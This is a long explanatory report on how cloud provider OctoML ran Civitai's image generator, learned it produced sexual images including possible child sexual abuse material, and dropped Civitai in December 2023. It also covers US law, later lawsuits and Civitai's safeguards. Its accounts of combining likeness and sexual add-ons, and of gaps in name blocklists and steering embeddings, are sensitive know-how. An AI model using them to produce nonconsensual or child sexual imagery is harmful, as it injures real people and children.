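# Civitai and OctoML: the end of a cloud partnership over generated sexual imagery, December 2023

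## What were Civitai and OctoML, and how did one depend on the other?

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating AI models and use them to make pictures. In the autumn of 2023, its picture generator ran on a service from OctoML, which used Amazon's servers. OctoML ended the arrangement in December 2023. Days earlier, the technology news site 404 Media had reported in *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, based on leaked documents, that the service had produced images that "could be categorized as child pornography", an older legal term for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

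Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded Civitai in 2022. He told its story to Sharon Goldman of VentureBeat in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted as *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. A friend had shown him Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in August 2022. He found it slow and limited in style, and switched to Stable Diffusion, a rival model that anyone could download and modify. People were sharing modified versions on Reddit and Discord, and Maier wanted a place to browse them. The site opened that November with 50 models. It had 100,000 users by January 2023, a million by March and about 3 million registered users by November. By December, members were adding about 500 models a day. The staff grew from four people in June to fifteen in December, and Maier said half of them worked on content moderation.

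In November 2023, Civitai announced a $5.1 million seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm.

### Image models and their add-ons

An image model is a trained file that turns a text prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt at every step. A full copy of such a model, which hobbyists call a checkpoint, can take up several gigabytes. Many checkpoints on Civitai are copies trained further so that all their images lean towards a particular style, such as anime or photography.

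A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a file, much smaller than a checkpoint, that adapts the checkpoint to one person, character, style or concept. A user who wants a particular character can load a LoRA trained on it instead of struggling to describe it in ever more elaborate prompts (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A model consists largely of big tables of numbers. If W is one of these tables, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. The LoRA is small because it stores only B and A. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of width 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. According to OctoML's *OctoAI Provides Fastest Stable Diffusion XL Endpoint*, training a LoRA for a specific person, object or style takes 10 to 15 images and about ten minutes.

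An embedding, or textual inversion, is usually even smaller. The model converts the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, and an embedding adds a new list, learned from examples. It acts like an extra word that steers the picture towards or away from something.

Users can combine these files in a single picture, which led to much of Civitai's later trouble. One member can upload a model of a real woman's face and another a model of a sexual act. Neither upload is by itself a sexual picture of her, but a user can combine them to make one.

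### Hosting files and generating pictures

Civitai did two separate things with these models, and it needed OctoML for only one of them.

Civitai hosted image models that members uploaded and other members downloaded. Anyone with a good enough graphics card could then run them at home with no further contact with Civitai. The company conceded to VentureBeat that it cannot control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), which describes Civitai as perhaps the largest and fastest-growing marketplace for image models, explains why this is hard to police. A host can judge a model by its maker's intentions, by known misuse, or by what people are likely to do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check, since the title and description usually make them clear. Finding actual misuse requires monitoring what happens outside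 the platform, which few moderation teams have the resources to do.

Civitai also generated pictures. It tested a generator internally in June 2023 and launched it in September. Visitors could choose a model, type a prompt and get a picture back without owning any special hardware. By December, according to the company, users were making 3 million images a day with it. The generator largely avoided the problem that Gorwa and Veale describe, because every request passed through the company's systems as readable text and every result passed back through them as a picture.

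### OctoML and its work for Civitai

OctoML was older and much better funded than Civitai. Luis Ceze, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, co-founded it in Seattle in 2019, as GeekWire reported. Its founding team had created Apache TVM, an open-source compiler that translates a trained model into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Ceze (2021), in *OctoML Raises $85M Series C to Accelerate ML Deployment for Enterprises Everywhere*, put the company's total funding at $132 million, about 26 times what Civitai later raised in its seed round.

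At first OctoML sold tools for making customers' models run faster. In June 2023 it began offering to run the models as well. *OctoML launches OctoAI, an AI compute service* (Roesch, 2023) introduced OctoAI as a service to "run, tune (or customize), and scale" generative models. This made OctoML an inference provider, a company that runs trained models on its own or rented computers and returns the output to a customer. OctoML also promoted the service as economical. Nvidia's A100 chips were scarce, and OctoML said it could get the required performance from the A10G, which was easier to find.

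Civitai was one of two customers showcased in that launch announcement. Roesch wrote that the OctoAI team had worked closely with Civitai for months, that pilot tests had gone very well, and that Civitai was planning a service to generate images from any checkpoint on its site. Maier wrote in the same post that he wanted his team to focus on its community "and not spend time on Machine Learning Ops". That choice made sense for a company that had only just grown beyond four employees.

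The two companies were open about their relationship. OctoAI's *Builder's Roundtable* listed Maier and Jason Knight, an OctoML vice president, among the speakers for a panel on 13 September. In November OctoAI (2023) announced a fuller image-generation product and promoted the ability to import LoRAs, checkpoints and embeddings from Civitai. So Civitai was a customer of OctoML and a source of material for OctoML's other customers.

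The announcement lists a price of $0.0015 each for certain images, including those from customised versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At that rate, 3 million images a day would cost about $4,500 a day, or $1.6 million a year. Civitai may well have paid less, but even with a steep discount the bill would have been large for a company that had $5.1 million in seed money and was not yet charging users for images. The account was probably important to OctoML too. Its engineers wrote in November of "millions of customer image generations a day" across the whole service, and if Civitai's own figure is roughly right, Civitai accounted for a large part of them.

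### The path of a request

Suppose someone on Civitai chooses a checkpoint, adds a LoRA and types a prompt. Civitai's software sends the prompt and the choice of models to OctoAI. In a tutorial from the software company Docker, an example OctoAI image request includes the version of Stable Diffusion to use and the text describing the picture, among other settings.

OctoAI then has to get the right files onto the right machine. *Building the OctoAI Asset Orchestrator* (Fromm, Piszczek and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service keeps popular files in fast storage and fetches the others as requests come in. The model then generates the picture, which goes back to Civitai to be displayed to the user. In the paper's load test on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger version of the model, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture took 30 steps and an average of 2.86 seconds.

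Fromm and colleagues described the general product, so Civitai's own connection may have differed in its details. But 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* confirms the same basic arrangement, in which OctoML takes the prompts that Civitai users type and generates the images on servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm.

Each company could see and stop different things. Civitai had the user's account, the prompt, the choice of models and the returned picture. It could refuse or change a prompt, withdraw a model from the generator or ban the user. OctoML did not need to know who the user was, but it needed the prompt to make a picture, and it had the picture before Civitai did. It could therefore reject results, and in December it did so with a filter that returned the message "Blocked by OctoML". It had no control over Civitai's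 library of files or over copies on home computers.

Amazon supplied cloud computing to OctoML and could in principle have cut it off, although cloud companies do not ordinarily read what their customers process. Civitai also used another Amazon product, the image-recognition service Rekognition, to flag pictures that broke its rules.

Outsiders could see only what people chose to post on Civitai, but OctoML's machines also handled pictures that nobody posted and prompts that failed. OctoML therefore held evidence of what Civitai's users wanted to generate. When OctoML's internal messages leaked in December, 404 Media also viewed prompts in which Civitai users had tried to generate CSAM and sexual images of real people.

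### Buzz and bounties

In October 2023 Civitai introduced Buzz, an on-site currency. Users could buy it at 1,000 Buzz to the dollar, or earn it by contributing to the site, such as by posting, reacting to other people's images or reporting content that broke the rules. Civitai did not charge Buzz for generating images while OctoML was producing them. Civitai's 2024 announcement *Buzz changes* dates the first charges for on-site generation to April of that year.

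Buzz did pay for bounties. A bounty is a public request, with a reward attached, for a model or image that somebody wants. Maier said the idea dated from December 2022, when he noticed people on Discord and Patreon offering one another tips for custom work. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, who collected the public listings from 15 October 2023 onwards, describe the routine. The requester posts a title, a description and usually some example images, other users compete with entries, and the reward goes to one or more winners. They found no comparable feature on rival sites. (They also date Civitai's 3 million registered users to November 2024, which looks like a slip of a year.)

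Civitai allowed bounties for models of real people. Its representative gave VentureBeat the example of a model that makes photorealistic pictures of Tom Cruise. Only the person who posted the bounty could see the entries. Anyone publishing the resulting model on Civitai had to supply at least three sample images, which were moderated like other uploads. Site policy prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but it didn't cover what the requester did with the model outside Civitai, and a likeness of a private person has fewer innocent uses than one of Tom Cruise.

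### The reports of August to November 2023

404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* appeared in August, before Civitai opened its generator to the public, and covered the site as a host for models. 404 Media found thousands of pornographic models there, one with more than 75,000 downloads, alongside models of specific real people. Civitai's rules forbade combining the two, but 404 Media saw the resulting sexual images of real people, made without their consent, on Civitai itself, on its Discord server and elsewhere. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the threat now extended to "anyone with even a modest digital footprint". A week later 404 Media examined Tensor.Art, a competitor that combined a model library with a web-based generator. Civitai added a generator to its own library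 in September.

On 13 November, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the bounties on Civitai sought likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one targeted a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty, called it "beyond hurtful". Maier later said that Civitai had removed the bounty on her, though Alves had never contacted the company. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* followed within days. Civitai published its press release about the investment minutes after the reporters asked for comment.

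Maier thought the coverage was unfair. He told Goldman, in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, that bad actors were "such a small portion" of the site's use, and the company said less than 20% of posted content was "PG-13" or above. He also defended hosting legal adult material (NSFW, or "not safe for work"), saying that hobbyists who trained models on nude bodies had ended up improving faces and hands for everyone. He may have a point, but it concerns adult content in general, while 404 Media's main complaint was about consent.

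The reports established that nonconsensual images existed and that the site's tools helped people make them, but did not measure how common they were. The company's percentage covered only images that users posted. At 3 million pictures a day, even one abusive image in a thousand would be 3,000 a day. OctoML was better placed than any reporter to check how common such images were, and it had put its vice president on a panel with Maier a few weeks after the August investigation.

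## What did OctoML know, and why did it leave?

OctoML's staff knew before the public did that Civitai's generator could produce sexual images of apparent minors, but the company dropped Civitai as a customer only after the story came out.

### The leaked messages

On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published its story about OctoML, based on documents and messages from the company's Slack. In the most serious message, one of OctoML's founders wrote that the third most downloaded image model on Civitai, a "pretty SFW model" (safe for work), had generated "unethical/shocking content—read something could be categorized as child pornography". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* quotes the message, and Best of AI's summary of the story names the founder as Thierry Moreau. He said he had seen examples himself, and that the prompt behind them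 was short and fairly innocent.

The innocent prompt is worrying because a website can ban someone who asks for abusive images, but this user may not have asked for any. The model's training is probably the cause. Hobbyists train many models on large amounts of pornography, and a model that tends to produce nudity may add it to a picture of anyone, including a child. Nobody is known to have published an examination of this model, so this explanation remains a guess.

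OctoML's employees argued about the account repeatedly in a Slack channel for AI ethics. Many had misgivings about what they were helping Civitai's users make, and some worried about OctoML's legal position. OctoML decided to keep Civitai as a customer but stop publicising the relationship. It used Civitai as an example in a case study on its website without naming it. In November, however, OctoML was still advertising that its own customers could import files from Civitai.

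It is unclear exactly how long OctoML had known. Maier complained to Goldman that 404 Media had used figures from June 2023, when Civitai was still testing its generator internally. According to AIPressRoom's repost of the interview, the disputed figure was that 60% of a sample of 50,000 images was NSFW. Maier meant this as a defence, and it is fair to question how representative the sample was. But if the figures came from OctoML's own records, as seems likely, OctoML had a good idea of what people made with the service in the same month that it presented Civitai as a showcase customer. The 60% doesn't contradict Civitai's own figure of less than 20%, which covered only posted images.

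Most NSFW material is legal, so the 60% figure does not show how many images depicted apparent minors. The evidence for those images is mainly Moreau's message, along with the prompts that 404 Media viewed. "Could be categorized" was a worried engineer's judgement in a chat channel. It may well have been right, but no court or published forensic review is known to have classified the images.

### From publication to termination

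OctoML went from keeping Civitai to dropping it in five days:

- **Tuesday 5 December:** 404 Media published the story. Civitai added two safeguards to its generator the same day.
- **Thursday 7 or Friday 8 December:** OctoML began blocking sexual images made for Civitai.
- **Saturday 9 December:** OctoML announced that it was ending the relationship.

Civitai probably announced the block on Thursday or Friday evening. A community manager called Faeia posted the news on the chat service Discord at 9:32 PM Eastern time, a few hours after OctoML had notified Civitai, but 404 Media does not name the day. On the Thursday, 404 Media's reporters could still get sexual images of some celebrities from the generator. They would have had trouble doing so with OctoML's filter running, since it blocked even a plain request for a nude woman. By Saturday morning, Civitai had already updated the web page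 that explained the block.

Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that OctoML at first indicated it would keep working with Civitai, with new measures to curb harmful images. If the dating above is right, OctoML abandoned that plan less than two days after the block. It then told 404 Media that leaving "aligns with our commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI". The statement did not mention the leaked messages or the earlier decision to stay.

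### Possible reasons for leaving

OctoML presented its departure as a matter of principle. Some of its staff clearly had principles about this, since they had argued privately over keeping Civitai as a customer. But the company had already weighed their concerns and kept the customer. Principle alone could explain the departure only if OctoML had learned something new, or changed its mind about what it already knew, in the days around publication. There is no public sign that it learned anything new.

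Publicity explains the timing much better, because OctoML could no longer hide the account after 5 December. It had earlier chosen to keep Civitai but hide its name, which suggests that managers had already thought about how the account would look to outsiders.

Legal risk is harder to separate from publicity. The images' legal status did not change between 4 and 6 December, but by the 6th prosecutors and victims' lawyers could read that a founder of OctoML had recognised a possible crime. If the company had carried on after that, it would have struggled to plead ignorance. Its lawyers might therefore have told it to leave even if nobody there cared about the headlines.

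Amazon may also have played a part, though there is no public evidence that it complained or threatened to cut OctoML off. Its acceptable use policy forbids customers to use its cloud, or let others use it, for content that promotes child sexual exploitation. Rules like these make a company responsible for what its own customers do with the service. By May 2024 OctoML, then operating as OctoAI (2024), had a similar policy, which made developers who built on its service "responsible for ensuring their users" obeyed its rules too.

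The decision also had a commercial side. By the time OctoML announced its departure, Civitai was openly looking for another supplier and telling users to send their complaints about the filter to OctoML. If 60% of requests were still for NSFW images and Civitai paid the list price, which would have come to about $4,500 a day, the block would have cost OctoML about $2,700 a day. Leaving altogether would then have cost only the remaining $1,800. These numbers are very rough, but leaving on Saturday was probably much cheaper than it would have been on Monday.

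The most likely explanation is that publication forced the decision, through embarrassment, legal advice or both, but the sequence of events can't prove it. OctoML may already have been planning to leave, or its employees may have finally won the argument that week. The leaker presumably disapproved of the Civitai account and may not have passed on everything OctoML did about it in private.

### US law on generated images of minors

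The legal worries were reasonable because the law was, and still is, complicated. The definition of child pornography in Section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code covers some computer-generated images as well as photographs of abuse. A generated image counts if it is "indistinguishable" from a picture of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct, meaning that an ordinary viewer would take it for one. An image also counts if someone created or altered it to make an identifiable child appear to be engaged in such conduct. Drawings and cartoons do not meet the "indistinguishable" test.

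Congress chose this wording after the Supreme Court struck down a provision of an earlier law that banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court reasoned that wholly invented images record no crime and create no victims by their production. In 2003 Congress passed the narrower definition, along with a separate ban, section 1466A, on obscene depictions of minors. That ban covers cartoons and applies whether or not the child exists, but prosecutors usually have to persuade a jury that the material is obscene by community standards and has no serious artistic or other value.

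A defendant facing most charges over an "indistinguishable" image can also win by proving that nobody used a real minor to make it, unless the image shows an identifiable child. Generative models complicate this defence because they may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. A report by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory documents CSAM in a major dataset used to train AI models. The report is linked from *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a Stanford Law School podcast episode with Thiel and his colleague Riana Pfefferkorn. It is an open question whether training a model on a picture of a child amounts to "using" that child to make the model's later images.

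The legal status of the images at OctoML depends on facts that are not public, because different rules apply to a photorealistic picture of an invented child, a cartoon, and a doctored likeness of a real child. The law was less familiar in December 2023 than it is now. In March 2024, more than three months after OctoML left, the FBI issued its public warning that AI-generated CSAM is illegal.

### The duty to report

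Section 2258A of the same title requires online providers to report apparent child pornography to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The duty begins when a provider has actual knowledge of the material. Providers do not have to search for it.

OctoML was plausibly a provider in this sense. The law covers any "remote computing service", a company that offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network, and OctoML sold processing. No known ruling applies the term to an inference provider. If the term does apply, Moreau's message could be evidence of actual knowledge, although OctoML could argue that "could be categorized" expresses doubt. In 2023, a first knowing and wilful failure to report carried a fine of up to $150,000. In May 2024, Congress raised the maximum to $600,000 for most companies and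 $850,000 for the largest.

The reporting duty covers child pornography as section 2256 defines it, but the offences that trigger a report do not include section 1466A. A provider that finds an obscene cartoon of a child may therefore be looking at a crime it has no duty to report, which matters for a site full of anime. There is no public record of whether OctoML reported anything to NCMEC.

### Liability for supplying the computing

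It is less clear whether OctoML could have been liable for the images themselves. The main federal offences, such as distribution and possession, require the defendant to act knowingly. A company whose machines make millions of pictures a day can truthfully say that its employees see almost none of them. That argument gets weaker once staff have seen some, traced them to a particular model and kept running it.

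Victims can also sue for damages. OctoML could have argued that it sold a general service, and cited *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In that case, decided in May 2023, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the Islamic State the same services as everyone else. Plaintiffs could reply that Twitter carried material that other people had made, whereas OctoML's machines made the pictures. That difference would also weaken a defense under Section 230, the law that shields online services from most civil claims over content that someone else provides. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges.

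Amazon, which rented out servers, was in a better position than OctoML because, as far as anyone has shown, it knew nothing about the images. OctoML ran the software and handled every prompt and picture, which put its position somewhere between Amazon's and Civitai's.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Several lawsuits filed in 2026 may clarify the law. None of them is known to name Civitai or OctoML as a defendant.

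In March, three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in California against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say that someone used a phone app to turn real photographs of the girls into CSAM. They also allege in the complaint that xAI licensed its model to other companies' apps and produced CSAM for those apps' customers on its own servers, which is unusually close to the OctoML case. If a court accepts that a company can be liable for images it makes for another company's users, other inference providers will have reason to worry. They would still have a defence that xAI lacks, which is that they did not design the model.

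The plaintiffs amended the complaint in July to add two more women and a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the new complaint says the app used against the Tennessee teenagers relied on Stability AI's tools. Stability AI's position is nearly the reverse of OctoML's, because it built the model and released it for anyone to download, and it generally cannot see what people ask the model to make. The plaintiffs argue it could have restricted the model before release. They say it did so in version 2, then loosened the restrictions when users disliked them. Stability AI replied that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

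The claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs also rely on Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain sexual crimes committed against them as minors, and on a trafficking law that covers companies that knowingly benefit from a venture when they "should have known" it involved trafficking. Criminal law sets a higher bar. But the proposed classes include only people whose real childhood images were altered. An invented child cannot sue, so even a complete victory for these plaintiffs might not cover images like the ones Moreau described, if those showed no real people.

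The case also shows how little a report to NCMEC may achieve. In their July account, the lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that a man used Grok to make roughly 7,000 explicit images from one photograph of his stepdaughter as a child. xAI's report on him allegedly left out every generated image and the internet address that would have helped the police find him. The lawyers say NCMEC found that 90% of xAI's reports were not actionable. NCMEC has said that many companies leave out such details because the law does not require them.

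Another proposed class action followed in August. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports the plaintiff's claim that xAI used pictures of her abuse to generate new ones. The claim would bring the question about training data before a court.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits under their states' consumer protection laws (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). These laws let a state argue that a company misled the public about its safeguards, without having to prove that the company committed a child pornography offence. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, 2026). The defendants are Musk companies, including SpaceX, the social platform X and the former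 xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

All of these defendants made an image model or belong to the group of companies that made and distributed one. No court has yet ruled on a company that only runs other people's models, as OctoML did for Civitai.

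### What became of OctoML

OctoML renamed itself OctoAI, after its computing service, and continued to sell image generation. Its technical guide, *Trust & Safety API responses*, describes a prompt filter and an image classifier for detecting NSFW content.

Nvidia bought OctoML in September 2024. BigDATAwire (2024) cites a reported price of about $165 million, or possibly more than $250 million including debt and other items. The lower figure is not much more than the $132 million investors had put in. Nvidia declined to comment on the deal to GeekWire. There is no evidence that the Civitai affair led to the sale. Luis Ceze, OctoML's chief executive, became a vice president at Nvidia. The service that had generated Civitai's images closed to all customers on 31 October 2024, less than 17 months after its launch.

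## What safeguards were added, and what did they achieve?

The two companies added three safeguards in the week that 404 Media published its story. Before generation, Civitai checked prompts for the names of certain celebrities alongside sexual terms. During generation, a mandatory embedding called "Civitai Safe Helper (Minor)" steered the model away from depicting children. After generation, OctoML's filter checked the image for sexual content.

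Only Civitai's embedding specifically targeted CSAM. The celebrity block protected famous people. OctoML's filter covered sexual pictures of anyone, so it would have caught CSAM along with a lot of legal material.

### The block on celebrity names

Checking prompts saves computing time, because the company can reject a request before generating an image. Errors typically arise because the check covers only the words of the prompt. It can miss a name that nobody thought to include, or block a harmless sentence that happens to contain the wrong combination of words.

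When 404 Media tested the block on Thursday 7 December, it stopped requests for nude pictures of two famous singers, but the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities. The reporters did not publish how many names they tried, so the extent of the gaps is unclear. A block on celebrities' names also does not protect private people, and a bounty had targeted a private person a month earlier.

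### The compulsory embedding

Civitai already offered an optional embedding, Civitai Safe Helper, for users who wanted less sexual results. It added another that users could not turn off, and applied it whenever it detected "a prompt featuring a mature theme or keyword". Civitai described the new embedding as a way to prevent the model from generating children, or at least to steer it away from doing so as far as the technology allowed. The embedding did steer the model, but it did not fully prevent such images.

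At each step of generation, a diffusion model estimates which part of the half-finished picture is noise. It usually makes two estimates, one using the prompt and one using a reference text. The reference text can be blank, or it can be a "negative prompt" that lists things to avoid. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two:

estimate used = r + w(p − r)

The guided estimate is r + w(p − r), where p is the estimate with the prompt, r is the estimate with the reference text, and w, often around 7, sets the strength of the guidance. If r is 0.2 and p is 0.3 at some point in the picture, a strength of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.9. Repeating this over several dozen steps moves the picture towards what the prompt describes and away from what the negative prompt describes.

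An embedding can go in either the prompt or the negative prompt. Hobbyists often train one on badly drawn hands or blurry faces and put it in the negative prompt to get cleaner pictures. Civitai's description fits that use, but it is unclear from the passages 404 Media quoted where the company placed its embedding.

In both positions, the embedding leaves the model itself unchanged, which makes it weaker than a LoRA, according to *Embeddings*, a guide from Runware, a company that sells image generation. A model that could already draw a child could still do so with the embedding, but with a lower probability. The safeguard fails if the embedding's effect is too weak, and too strong an effect can distort pictures of adults.

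The embedding probably would not have helped in the case that OctoML co-founder Thierry Moreau described, because Civitai applied it only after detecting a mature theme and the prompt in that case was fairly innocent. Nobody has published a test of how well the embedding worked. Outsiders could hardly run one lawfully, since any failure could produce CSAM.

An embedding also needs remaking for model families that process text differently. In *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (2025), Civitai wrote that its protections had worked well with older families such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked its members to help build better protections.

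### OctoML's image filter

A filter on finished pictures checks the image itself, however the user worded the request. Such filters usually score each picture, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold blocks more explicit pictures but also more innocent ones.

OctoML seems to have set a low threshold for its filter to block images. Faeia, Civitai's community manager, called it "a very conservative NSFW filter" that would probably block "perfectly safe images". Civitai had an interest in saying so, and it didn't say how many safe images were blocked. The blocked request for a nude woman shows only that the filter covered legal adult nudity.

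Because OctoML's filter blocked all sexual images, it did not have to judge anyone's age. Metaphysic, a film-effects company, later told the child-safety nonprofit Thorn that its detectors for sexual content were about 95% accurate, but that its age-estimation tools generally did worse. A site that permits adult nudity but forbids CSAM has to rely on those less accurate age estimates. OctoML's filter avoided this problem but also blocked lawful adult images, and Civitai lost the filter within days, when OctoML left.

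### The disputed figures

Civitai's critics have cited the June 2023 sample, in which 60% of the material was NSFW, while the company has said that less than 20% of posted content is "PG-13" or above.

The June sample is large enough, since a random sample of 50,000 images would have a margin of error under half a percentage point. Maier's objection to Goldman about internal testing has more merit, because a small group of testers may have wanted different pictures from the public that arrived in September.

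The two figures also describe different populations. Generated images include near-duplicates and other pictures that users never meant to show anyone, while some posted images were made on home computers. In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) counted 2.74 million images shared on the site up to 15 December 2023. By the company's account, the generator was making more images in a single day than users had posted in 13 months.

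The proportions were similar in 2024. Civitai reported that it removed 730,000 images that year for breaking its rules, or 1.8% of those published. This implies that about 41 million images were published, or 110,000 a day, equivalent to less than 4% of the 3 million generated daily. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) draws on more than 40 million user-generated images, but even these are only a small part of what users made.

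Civitai's figure of "less than 20%" is hard to believe, even for posted images. Wei and colleagues found that 72% of the images carried at least one tag related to NSFW content. Their broad definition included the tag "sexy attire", but Civitai's own rating guide, reproduced by Ghosh and colleagues, puts sexy attire under PG-13, so the company's figure should have included it too. The guide may be newer than the figure, and automatic tags are often wrong. Those differences could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

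According to 404 Media, an archived copy of the embedding's page shows that Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by 8:30 PM GMT on 5 December. The share of requests that were explicit depends on when Civitai switched the embedding on, and the company did not publish the time. At 3 million images a day, the share would be 47% if the embedding had been running for 24 hours, 55% if it started at midnight and 90% if it started at 8 AM. A 10:30 AM start would put the share above 100%. One user wrote on Discord that day of having noticed the embedding "last night", so it may have been running since before midnight.

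The counter recorded pictures whose prompts had set off a detector for mature themes, whether or not the pictures themselves were sexual. The detector may have been oversensitive, and the 1.4 million figure is certainly not a count of attempts to make CSAM. Still, it suggests that mature requests were a large part of the generator's traffic, which fits the June sample better than it fits the company's figure for posted content.

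### Maier's defence and Thiel's criticism

Goldman asked Maier why he did not ban adult content. Maier replied that he had grown up Mormon and was "not a huge fan of pornography", but stood by his argument that NSFW models had led to better faces and hands. A model stores everything it has learned in the same tables of numbers, so poor training on one part of the body can spoil another. Maier said, for example, that a model poorly trained on genitals may draw odd-looking fingers. He also cited the New Testament parable in which servants leave the weeds in a field until harvest to avoid pulling up the wheat with them.

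The technical claim is plausible, but it is a much stronger reason to let people train and share adult models than to let a public generator return sexual pictures. Civitai could have kept the models and filtered the output, as OctoML's filter briefly did. The more practical objection was that users would have hated it. "Having NSFW content made Civitai unique," one of them complained when the filter arrived.

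On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report on training data and named Civitai as an example of a platform that lacked safety measures against making images of children. He had found more than 3,200 images of suspected CSAM in LAION, an index of about 5.8 billion online images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that he wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download.

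Thiel was talking about downloads, which the embedding did not cover because it worked only in Civitai's own generator. Taken literally, though, his criticism was too harsh, since Civitai had introduced the embedding two weeks earlier. Civitai did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. Removing the old model would also have had limits. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that worked on the investigation, pointed out that many people already had it on their own machines: "We can't take that back."

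### The commitments with Thorn

In April 2024 Civitai joined Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other large AI companies in committing to child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit. The companies promised to guard against CSAM when they develop, release and maintain their products, and to report on their progress. Thorn collected most of the progress information by survey and did not audit it, so nearly everything known about Civitai's safeguards since then comes from Civitai.

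Portnoff (2024) reports in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Civitai was using keywords and machine learning that summer to flag suspicious prompts, which it sent to human reviewers. More than six months after losing OctoML's filter, it still had no automatic filter on its generator's output.

Civitai had, however, adopted a stronger method of steering, called semi-permeable membranes. These are add-ons trained to erase particular concepts from a model. They resemble extremely narrow LoRAs, and they alter the model's internal calculations instead of adding words to the prompt. Civitai trained several on different concepts and merged them into one. It also offered some models only through its own generator, where it could apply these protections, and not for download.

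Progress was uneven. According to Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024), Civitai said other work had taken priority, and it updated only its statistics. By January 2025 it was scanning every picture from the generator for signs of minors and sexual content. Portnoff (2025), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, and Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, give these running totals from April 2024 onwards:

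| | To January 2025 | To April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged for child sexual exploitation | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| Generated images confirmed as CSAM | 178 | 191 |
| Models removed as capable of producing such material | 198 | 282 |

Civitai said the 252,511 prompts were 0.027% of all requests. That implies about 935 million requests in nine and a half months, or a little over 3 million a day, so Maier's figure for December 2023 was at least plausible.

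The number of warnings is less informative than it looks, because someone almost certainly calculated it instead of counting. In both columns it is exactly five times the number of flagged prompts. Civitai said it shows warnings before establishing what a user intends, which would explain a higher number but hardly an exact multiple.

Civitai flagged prompts at much the same pace throughout, but confirmed only 13 new images between January and April 2025, after 178 in the previous nine months or so. The drop may have occurred because its safeguards became better at preventing such images or because its checks became worse at finding them.

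Civitai says that its image detectors are 75% to 80% accurate. That figure must describe something narrower than accuracy across all pictures, because detectors that misjudged one harmless picture in five would flag some 600,000 pictures a day, and Civitai says that people review every flagged picture. Without knowing what the figure measures, nobody outside the company can estimate how much CSAM the detectors miss. Civitai also said that it struggles to define consistent rules for anime-style images of children, and that it refers difficult cases to its senior moderators.

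Civitai reported all 191 confirmed images to NCMEC, or one for about every 1,770 flagged prompts. Invoke, a smaller image-generation company that made the same commitments, sent one report for each of its 3,302 flagged prompts. The rates differ because Civitai reports an image only after a reviewer has confirmed it, so a low number of reports is poor evidence that a generator is safe.

The biggest gap was in the model library. Portnoff and Simpson found that Civitai still did not test newly uploaded models for their ability to produce CSAM before hosting them. The company said it lacked the hardware to test every upload. In 2024 it hoped to have a trial system running "later this year", and in 2025 it again expected one later that year. It had also not yet extended its protections to every downloadable version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the kind of older model Thiel had wanted platforms to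 withdraw.

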